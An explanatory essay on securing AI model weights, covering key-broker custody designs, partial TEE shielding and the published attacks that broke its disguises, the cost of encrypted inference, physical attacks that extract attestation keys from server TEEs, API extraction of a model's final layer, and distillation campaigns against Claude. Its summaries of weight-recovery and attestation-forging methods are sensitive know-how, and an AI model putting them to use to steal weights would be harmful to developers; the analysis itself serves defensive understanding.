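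This description of the design is the vendor's own, given by Siddique in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and sets out the conditions for decrypting them, including which software measurements are acceptable and what evidence the hardware must supply. Both the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it. OPAQUE calls this service a key broker.

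When a TEE requests the key, the broker sends it a single-use challenge. The TEE has to include this challenge in its attestation, so a customer can't record a good attestation and reuse it later. The broker checks the signatures, the measurements and whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. It then encrypts the model key so that only that TEE can decrypt it, which means someone who forwards another machine's genuine attestation can't read the key.

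The manifest also sets a deadline for renewal. If the TEE doesn't renew its authorisation in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

| Task | Pay-TV | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the conditions | The ECM, which also carries the encrypted control word | The signed manifest |
| Checking them | The card in the customer's home | The key broker |
| Releasing the key | The card gives the receiver a new control word every few seconds | The broker gives the TEE the model key |
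| Extending or ending access | An EMM, or an expiry date on the card | Renewal before the deadline |
| After access ends | The card stops returning control words | The TEE stops serving and wipes the key |

Unlike the pay-TV card, the broker that checks the conditions can be somewhere the customer can't reach, provided the custodian isn't the customer. This is the most useful change, and it requires a two-way connection, which the broadcaster didn't have.

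Like an expiry date on a pay-TV card, the renewal deadline stops a customer from keeping access by blocking the messages that would end it. If the developer requires daily renewal, a customer whose access has been withdrawn could keep using the model for up to a day, but a network fault lasting more than a day would cut off a customer who had done nothing wrong.

However, the customer's own machine has to wipe the key. Siddique acknowledges that a working system needs a suitable source of time, presumably because a customer could otherwise set the clock back. He also says that the reference software's record of wiping a key does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The machine would also have to erase the decrypted weights.

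OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than the design is meant to provide. In Siddique's run, the broker released a key for an approved software measurement and withheld it when the measurement had changed. But the key was a placeholder and the attestations were artificial. Pogorelec notes that the broker and the protected program ran in one ordinary process, with no trusted execution environment (TEE).

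The test suite has the same limitation. All 91 cases across its four levels passed. They check the software's logic against artificial certificates and leave out the cryptographic verification of GPUs. This is a reasonable way to find programming mistakes, but a developer would still have to test the machine where it planned to put its weights. OPAQUE says that two separate builds of its software matched in all 5,948 files, and that it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But a successful exchange on a cloud server wouldn't show that the hardware could resist a hostile owner.

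Approval also doesn't make software safe. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, an attested program with an approved export function "still has that function". If the builder approves a loader that can save the weights to disk, perhaps because an engineer once needed this for a backup, the broker will release the key to it every time.

Pogorelec's most serious point is that the broker can verify that a signature is valid, but not whether it came from a genuine TEE or from someone who had extracted the signing key from the hardware. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this, and refers readers to published research on physical attacks. Once somebody reports the theft, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate and the broker can refuse it. But a thief who wants only one copy of the weights may need to use the key only once before the theft is reported.

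## Could a small secure chip guard a large model, as a smartcard guards a channel?

Running a whole model in a TEE requires an accelerator built for it. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, this slows most queries by less than 7%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). But most phones, laptops and older GPUs lack this feature. They may have a TEE on the CPU, but *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that a model there takes 112 times as long as normal to answer.

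Researchers have therefore tried to imitate the smartcard. They keep a small but necessary part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU, which does most of the computation. They hope the exposed part will be useless on its own, as a scrambled channel is without its control words.

### Splitting the work

A language model spends most of its time multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Multiplying a list *x* of *n* numbers by a table *W* with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, or about 16.8 million when *n* = 4,096. If the GPU does these multiplications and the TEE only corrects the 4,096 results, the TEE does a tiny fraction of the work.

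The GPU mustn't receive the true weights, so the developer disguises them first. SOTER, a design from 2022, multiplies them by a secret number. Suppose two weights are 2 and 3, and the inputs are 10 and 1. The true result is 2 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 23. If the secret number is 7, the GPU receives the weights 14 and 21 and calculates 161, which the TEE divides by 7 to get 23. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the weights instead, and the TEE holds the secret order that makes the model work.

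A much stronger disguise would add a separate random number to every weight. If *R* is the table of random numbers, the GPU returns

*x*(*W* + *R*) = *xW* + *xR*

and the TEE subtracts *xR*. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that calculating *xR* takes as much work as calculating *xW*, so the TEE might as well have run the model itself. Practical designs therefore use disguises with a simple structure, which the TEE can undo cheaply. Unfortunately, the same structure often helps a thief.

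### What the early designs gave away

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five early designs on small image classifiers. Each design kept part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). DarkneTZ kept the last layer there, Serdab the first four layers, and Magnitude the largest 1% of the weights. SOTER kept a random fifth of the layers in the TEE and disguised the others. ShadowNet disguised all the layers that held most of the weights and left them outside, keeping only the simple steps between them in the TEE.

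Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate a copy a simulated thief could build. The thief controlled the device, could ask the model a limited number of questions, and had a similar public model from the internet. For ResNet18, a classifier that sorted pictures into 100 categories, the thief's copy was right 15% of the time with the whole model in the TEE, between 70% and 79% with the five designs, and 82% with no protection. Over all the main tests, the thief's copies were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate with the five designs as with full shielding, and 4.3 times as accurate with no protection.

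Zhang and colleagues blamed the order of the steps, because the owners trained a public model on private data before deciding which part to hide. That training changed weights throughout the model, so whatever the owners didn't hide contained some of what they wanted to protect. The public model was a good first guess at the hidden part.

Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. The owner keeps the public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that never leave the TEE. Copies were then only 1.23 times as accurate as those made under full shielding. In a longer version of the work, *TEESlice* (2024), the TEE did an average of 0.089% of the computation for a set of image-recognition models built as transformers, the type of network that language models also use. Of these designs, TEESlice comes closest to the smartcard's division of labour.

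TEESlice suits a hospital or bank that adapts a public model to its own records. It doesn't help developers like Anthropic or OpenAI much, because their best models have no public part to leave outside the TEE. It can also be slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping all the additions to a public model in the TEE causes excessive delay, because data has to keep crossing between the TEE and the rest of the machine.

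### Designs for language models

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes a way to split a model whose weights are all secret. It breaks selected tables of weights into a sum of simple components, ranked by strength. A trusted machine keeps the few strongest, and the customer's machine gets the rest undisguised. The trusted machine could be a cloud server, so the customer doesn't need to own a TEE.

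Refael and colleagues tried this on three models, the largest being LLaMA2-7B, with 7 billion parameters. In each model, removing fewer than ten components from certain kinds of layer in a single block ruined the predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from about 10 into the thousands. They claim provable security, no loss of accuracy and little delay.

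The proof shows only that the messages between the two machines reveal nothing useful, provided that the exposed part is already useless to a thief. The researchers hypothesize that a language model can be split in this way, and their experiments support this. Even if the exposed part predicts badly, a thief may be able to repair it easily. When the researchers retrained the exposed part of one model on public data, its performance recovered only to a limited extent, and they suggest exposing less of the model to limit recovery further.

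Refael and colleagues also hide each message with fresh random numbers. The trusted machine has to calculate the matching corrections in advance, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a more formal treatment, adds that a real installation would still have to deal with weak random numbers and side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing.

Reusing random numbers saves time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the difference in a system like TransLinkGuard, protecting LLaMA-3 8B. With fresh random numbers, the user waited 187 seconds for the first piece of text. When the TEE made its random numbers by mixing values from a small stored set, the wait fell to 3.6 seconds.

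But the reuse allowed someone who controlled the rest of the machine to recover the weights exactly. Shielding cut the model's speed by more than nine-tenths, from 240 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) to 18, and would have protected the weights for only a few hours. The stolen copy ran at 240 tokens a second without the TEE and scored the same 82.34% on a test of school mathematics. Recovering one layer's secret took about 6 minutes for this model and about 100 minutes for one with 405 billion parameters.

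### A year of broken disguises

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, reviewed the lighter disguises and found that they shared a weakness, because the shuffled and rescaled weights were still recognisably similar to those of the public model the owner had started from. In tests on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, all small by current standards, the thief's copies were 1.67 times as good with these disguises as with full shielding, compared with 1.70 times as good without any protection.

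Wang and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which ran 2.83 times faster than putting the whole model in the TEE. They argued that undoing it would be as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument was faulty, and they also defeated the disguise in practice. They needed only the exposed weights and the public model, and didn't have to query the protected model. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

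LoRO, the design from Xiong et al., had looked especially attractive because it took only 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected model and lost no accuracy. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested its disguise, ArrowCloak's and three others on models of 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of their copies on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

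| Model | Parameters | Copy with the whole model shielded | Copy despite LoRO | Copy despite ArrowCloak | Copy with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 45.8% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 66.4% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 72.4% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 91.4% |

The disguises did stop a thief who tried to build on the weights without first undoing the disguise. The resulting model got about a third of the answers right, which is what guessing gives when each question has three possible answers.

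Zhou and colleagues also built a new disguise that, on average, brought the copies back down to the level of full shielding. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Wang, Guan and colleagues claim that *SLIM*, a design they presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, is robustly secure and up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises. These claims may be true, but ArrowCloak's evaluation was also impressive, and a developer would be wise to let others attack SLIM for a few years before trusting it with anything valuable.

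### Why a disguised model is not a scrambled channel

A television receiver unscrambles the picture before doing anything else with it, so the scrambling can destroy every visible pattern. The GPU, however, has to calculate with the disguised weights and return a result that the TEE can correct with little computation. This rules out ordinary encryption and leaves disguises that preserve much of the arithmetic.

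The models in most of these tests were adapted from public ones, so the thief also had a close relative of the secret model and needed to recover only the changes. A pirate with a scrambled film has no similar version to compare it with.

Missing pieces also matter less in a model than in a film. A pirate who lacks one control word loses ten seconds of the film and can't recover them from the rest. A thief who recovers most of a model's weights can often make up for the missing ones with a little training, because the copy doesn't have to match the original exactly to do the same job.

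Some of this is less worrying for the largest models. The attacks on ArrowCloak and LoRO relied on a related public model, which a thief won't have if the developer trains its model from scratch and never publishes a related one. Copying a classifier that chooses between a few answers is also easier than copying everything a large language model can do. But Saini and colleagues needed no related public model, and their method worked at 405 billion parameters.

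The developers with the most to lose have the least reason to split their models, because a rack of recent data-centre GPUs can run the whole model in a TEE with only a few per cent loss of speed. Partial shielding is mainly of interest for phones, cars and older machines, where the models are smaller and a leak does less harm. All the attackers in these tests succeeded without breaking into the TEE, so a better chip would not have stopped them.

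### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the choice between a weak disguise and a slow TEE, because both the weights and the answers would stay encrypted on the machine. The machine's owner could open it and copy its memory without learning anything about the model. SOTER's secret multiplier is a simplified version of the idea, since the GPU computes a usable result from disguised numbers. Real schemes also mix random noise into every encrypted number. The noise grows as the calculation proceeds, and the machine has to keep reducing it with a slow step called bootstrapping.

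The cost is still enormous. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, generated text with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. After they had cut the time almost ninefold, each token still took 544 seconds on an H100. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, would take 15 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one token from a model with a trillion parameters would take

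544 seconds × 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 124,000,000 = about 4.4 million seconds

or 51 days on one GPU. This is a crude extrapolation, and a developer would use many GPUs, but the gap is far too large for that to close.

Other measurements also suggest that running a model on encrypted data takes a lot of computation. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a model that analyses DNA took 1.86 hours to process a single input of 103 tokens. According to *AEGIS* (2026), running BERT on even 128 encrypted tokens takes four A100 GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the available methods and concluded that TEEs were the only practical way to protect a running language model.

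These systems also encrypt the user's question, rather than the weights, to hide it from the company running the model. The company keeps the weights in readable form on its own server. According to the DNA study, its encryption doesn't protect the model, and a determined user could work out the weights. In 2024, Refael and colleagues made the same observation about the field as a whole. Encrypting the weights would probably take even more computation, because after the first layer the machine would have to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers.

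Somebody also has to decrypt the answers. If the customer had the key, they could decrypt the weights with it. If the developer kept it, every answer would have to pass through the developer's servers, which many on-premises customers want to avoid. A small sealed device in the customer's building could instead hold the key and decrypt only the answers, much like a smartcard. But the device would need a way to distinguish an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model, or the customer could use it to decrypt the weights.

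In theory, cryptographic program obfuscation could let a developer do without the key holder. It turns a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can understand. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for one of the simplest possible programs, which checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, the result would fill 11.6 gigabytes, and each run would take 77 seconds.

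## Do today's secure processors withstand someone who can open the machine?

Computing on encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model, so a developer that wants to run one in a customer's building has to rely on a TEE. But the customer can open the machine, and the companies that make server processors do not promise that a TEE will protect the weights from someone who does. They designed TEEs mainly to keep out other software and administrators who log in remotely, whereas the makers of pay-TV cards and game consoles expected the owner to attack the device.

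### What the chipmakers promise

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. Nvidia's system for its GPUs is called Confidential Computing.

Intel (2026) describes TDX as protecting virtual machines from "the hypervisor, host OS, and cloud administrator". A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Intel's description leaves unclear whether the protection holds against an administrator who can also enter the server room. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to one group of researchers, states plainly that "physical vector attacks are out of scope". As for Nvidia, RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not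 yet resist physical attacks.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory and examines it elsewhere. But Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against someone who tampers with the connection between the processor and the memory while the machine is running.

Capacity is one reason for the gap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that SGX had stronger memory protection on ordinary PCs, where it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the protection on servers so that it could cover up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. A model with a trillion parameters would fill that terabyte, so the older design could not have held it.

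The chipmakers do not seem to have widened their promises in 2026. Intel's definition from that year still lists only software and administrators, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, warns that physical attacks "can break TEE guarantees". In November AMD did announce chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these belong to its Versal line, not its server processors.

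### Four attacks in a year

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four physical attacks on server TEEs. Each team fitted a small piece of hardware inside a server and also controlled the server's software, as a host normally does. The attacks were Battering RAM, announced by KU Leuven; WireTap, reported by SecurityWeek and in SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*; TEE.fail, carried out by Chuang and colleagues; and the most recent, described in *DDRop* by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026). DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of computer memory.

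| Attack | What it affected | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected servers |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000, second-hand | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000, second-hand | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD |
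| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, a protected machine's memory and forged attestations |

Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, a figure that is now much less reassuring.

The new prices understate the difficulty because they leave out the skilled work. De Meulemeester and colleagues exclude research, development and assembly from their $159. What Anderson and Kuhn classed as a "clever outsider" can now afford the equipment, but specialists had to devise the attacks. Later attackers can start from the published research.

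These attacks also require only brief physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues needed one short visit to the machine and did everything else in software. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. A technician replacing a faulty part would have plenty of time.

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also undermined the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted their keys from fully updated Intel machines, so trusting only updated machines would not have helped. They then passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. One of the applications they tested, a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's check while its work ran without any TEE protection.

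They did this through the CPU, which was the weak point, without breaking into the GPU's own memory. Even Nvidia's later Blackwell chips partly depend on the CPU.

DDRop's results depended on how the owner had set up TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers could read another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode. A stricter optional mode prevented this, but the researchers could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The forgery is more worrying for a developer, because the customer could run a loader that copied the weights to disk while the attestation showed the approved loader.

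These teams mostly went after keys and other data rather than the weights of a large model. But a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a blog critical of how companies market TEEs, lists an earlier attack, HyperTheft (2024), that extracted a model's weights. A thief with a forged attestation wouldn't need such an attack, because the developer's key service would send them the key.

### What the vendors did about it

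Intel and AMD did not dispute the 2025 findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote that it planned no mitigations, the same answer it had given to Battering RAM a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told Nvidia in June 2025, and that Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. De Meulemeester and colleagues also informed Intel and AMD before publishing DDRop.

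The vendors could have done little for machines already in use. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. Intel indicated much the same about TEE.fail, since an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory.

When pirates broke DirecTV's smartcards, the company could mail every subscriber a cheap new one. Replacing a compromised server processor is harder, because a new one costs thousands of dollars and only helps if the manufacturer has redesigned its memory protection.

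### Why one stolen key matters elsewhere

Someone who extracts an attestation key from one processor can use it on any computer. Chuang and colleagues could sign any attestation they liked without using a TEE, and it would appear to come from genuine Intel hardware. Pogorelec pointed out this limit in the Weight Custody Manifest.

A stolen attestation key is useful far from its original machine because the verifier typically trusts every processor with a valid certificate from the manufacturer. It resembles a cloned pay-TV card, which works in any home because all the genuine cards share a service key.

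This means a developer has to worry about machines beyond the sites where it installs its model. Suppose it uses 100 well-guarded sites, but its key service will release the decryption key to any up-to-date Intel server running the approved loader. A thief can buy such a server, extract the server's own key at home and use it to request the decryption key. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, but the developer may have kept them in ordinary storage, assuming they were useless without the key.

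*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who owns one machine and wants it to pass as another organisation's. It proposes that the organisation endorse its own machines, so that the chip's signature alone is no longer enough. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* would have the cloud provider sign a second statement, which the verifier matches with the chip's to confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre.

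Any of these would probably stop the thief who had bought a server. They help much less with an on-premises installation, because the customer's machine has to be on the approved list and the customer can open it. Even a perfect proof of location would only confirm that the weights were in the customer's building.

Revoking a stolen key is simpler than it was in pay-TV because each server has its own key, but someone has to discover the theft first. Secret, a blockchain network that used SGX, instead had one master key shared by all the computers that checked its transactions. Chuang and colleagues got that key by attacking a single machine, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

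Attestation has a related weakness that doesn't require a stolen key. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied connections in which a user checks a server's attestation before sending it data. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation and then receiving the data on a different, compromised machine. The problem affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

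### Breaking a TEE without opening the case

Intel and AMD do promise protection against the host's software, but researchers also broke parts of that protection in 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that let a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* reports another way for privileged software to read data from machines protected by SEV-SNP.

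*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack obtained the root secret behind the keys that sign attestations, again without opening the machine. With that secret, a host could run old, vulnerable firmware and present it as the current version, so a developer that refuses outdated machines could not reliably identify them.

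AMD gave the SKYFALL flaw an official vulnerability number, so it probably considered the attack in scope. But AMD doesn't accept responsibility for everything the host's software can do. Its *TDXRay* bulletin covers techniques for observing a protected machine's memory use from outside, which AMD classes as known and out of scope.

A customer with enough control over the software on an on-premises machine might therefore not need to touch the hardware to attack it. In Amazon's arrangement AWS operates the machines, which should make software-only attacks harder for the customer's staff. They would first have to get past AWS's controls, and AWS could notice the attempt.

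### The console that lasted twelve years

A device can withstand attacks by its owner for years. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013 and sold it to millions of people, many of whom would have liked to run copied games, but nobody publicly broke its hardware protection for more than 12 years.

The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen explained the break in an hour-long presentation at the RE//verse 2026 conference (Pure Xbox, 2026). TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The reports rest on Gaasedelen's work rather than on an admission by Microsoft, but a detailed public demonstration is good evidence of the break.

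The break was also limited. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use, though Microsoft can't patch it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says such a campaign involves between about 100,000 and several million restarts. By 2026 Microsoft had been selling a newer generation of consoles for more than five years, so the protection had lasted through most of the product's commercial life.

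Microsoft had tried to improve on its earlier consoles, as the security engineer Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk mentioned by Pure Xbox. The main reason for the difference from server TEEs is probably that Microsoft treated the owner as the attacker from the start and designed the chip accordingly, while Intel and AMD left much of that problem to whoever runs the data centre.

Twelve years of protection would be more than enough for most AI models, which would be obsolete by then. But the Xbox One's record is weaker evidence than it looks. Console hackers usually want credit for their work, so a long public silence suggests that they failed, whereas an intelligence service that had extracted a model's weights would keep quiet about it. The Xbox One may also have attracted less effort from hackers, since many players preferred its rival, the PlayStation 4.

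The console's design is also hard to copy for a large model. Microsoft could concentrate on one chip in a mass-produced box, but a rack of AI machines has many chips, and technicians must be able to replace parts. If built, the sealed module RAND proposes for SL5 would be closer to a console.

### Do cloud TEEs defeat the host?

Critics of cloud TEEs mostly object to the way companies sell them. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues that companies market TEEs as protection against the machine's operator, when the technology proves only narrow facts, such as which program a server loaded. Microsoft published a security rule in 2000 that a computer is no longer yours once a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to it. The article argues that this rule still holds despite encrypted memory and attestation.

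*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) likewise refers to "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues found good examples of this in blockchain services, which often let anyone join with their own server as long as it passes attestation. They showed that a dishonest operator of one such service, BuilderNet, could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month, relied on TDX to keep its operators honest, although Intel leaves physical security to those operators.

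Unmitigated Risk praises some secure hardware, including small sealed devices such as the YubiKey security key, because the person who holds the device also wants to protect the secret inside. When AI weights are on a customer's premises, the developer wants to protect them from the customer. A developer that followed the advice in the article's title would keep the weights in its own data centre.

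The usual reply is that a TEE was meant to work alongside the data centre's guards, cameras and sealed racks, with the host contractually liable if those fail. Intel made this argument after Battering RAM, when it urged customers to protect their machines physically. The chipmakers had also published the limits of their promises, so a careful buyer could have known about them.

This is a good defence of TEEs in a large commercial cloud. Most potential attackers there are remote, and a TEE makes their task harder even if they take over an administrator's account. The few who could attack in person have to get past guards.

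But the guards work for the host, so although they can stop a burglar or a single dishonest technician, they are no protection if the host itself decides to open the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways in, including tampering with a server during delivery and access compelled by a government, which guards would presumably allow if the police had a warrant.

In an on-premises installation, the guards and cameras belong to the customer unless the developer or AWS brings its own. The developer or AWS could put the machine in a sealed rack with an alarm. If someone opened the rack, the alarm would wipe the machine's memory, as the lid switch on a bank security module does, and cut the machine off from the key service. The alarm would have to act immediately, because if a camera only recorded a three-minute attack, the weights might already be stolen by the time the developer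 had the evidence.

Much of the remaining protection then has to come from the contract. That should work quite well with a bank, which has assets to seize and a reputation to protect. A government that ordered its own staff to open the rack would be much harder to sue, particularly if the case had to be heard in its own courts.

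## What can still leak from a model that only its provider holds?

When a developer runs its model in its own data centre, customers can't open the machine because they have only an API. But a rival can still learn from the model's answers, and a thief can still try to steal the weights through the developer's staff or computers.

### The final layer for $20

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reported the first extraction of precise information about the weights of commercial language models. For less than $20 in API fees, the researchers recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Earlier methods could reconstruct small neural networks almost exactly from enough queries, but they didn't work on commercial language models, which are far larger and have a different structure.

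A language model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the set of scores, so the scores can't all vary freely. LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, computes 32,000 scores from 8,192 internal numbers. In a tiny model with two internal numbers and three scores, each set of scores could be plotted as a point in a room, and all the points would lie on one flat sheet. Anyone who saw enough points could work out the sheet's tilt, which comes from the final layer's weights. They still couldn't tell how the two internal numbers map to positions on the sheet, so they would know the layer only up to a change of coordinates.

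The team needed only an ordinary customer's access. At the time, the API returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the probability of tokens they chose. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the team recovered only the length of the internal list, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission, deleted the data, and told every company they knew was vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

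The final layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it contains

32,000 × 8,192 = about 262 million weights

or 0.4% of the total, and it can't answer questions without the other layers. A competitor might be more interested in the length of the internal list, which gives a clue to the model's overall size. Carlini and colleagues were mainly concerned that someone might extend the method to recover more. Their work also showed that an API can reveal some of the weights even though it returns only answers and probabilities.

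### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor can build a similar model without the weights by using distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher". According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the student traditionally learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on ordinary written answers, or on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The teacher can also grade the student's work.

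In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Those exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Alibaba's campaign targeted Claude's reasoning, and names Zhipu and Xiaomi among the other companies accused.

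| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and marking answers |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning |

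Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. If the developer revokes a stolen key, it may cut off an honest customer.

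A provider also can't tell whether an account is being used to copy its model from the number of questions alone. The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. If 3,500 accounts produced all of Alibaba's exchanges, they averaged about 43,000 each, or roughly 470 a day for three months. A legitimate business that runs automated software could easily ask that many. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one request, aimed at the same narrow skill.

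### How good is the evidence?

These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for the export controls that restrict their access to chips. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against its product plans. These claims are fairly specific, but outsiders can't check them without the account records.

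*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Three weeks earlier, the National Security Agency and other American agencies had issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

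The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered an earlier version of the accusation in June, when Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, and says that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms, which Tian's argument doesn't address.

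### An approximation that may be good enough

Distillation resembles re-streaming, in which a pirate subscribes to a channel and sends the decrypted picture to others. Both copy what the customer receives without extracting the model's weights or the smartcard's keys, so a stronger TEE or smartcard wouldn't prevent either. But a recording of a film is the whole product, while an answer from Claude is only one example of what the model can do. A student model has to generalise from many such examples, and it learns an approximation of the original.

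Unlike the recording, the student can answer questions that nobody put to the teacher. A re-streaming pirate has nothing new to show once the subscription ends, whereas a distiller whose accounts are closed keeps a working model. The distiller still needs access again when the teacher improves. MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

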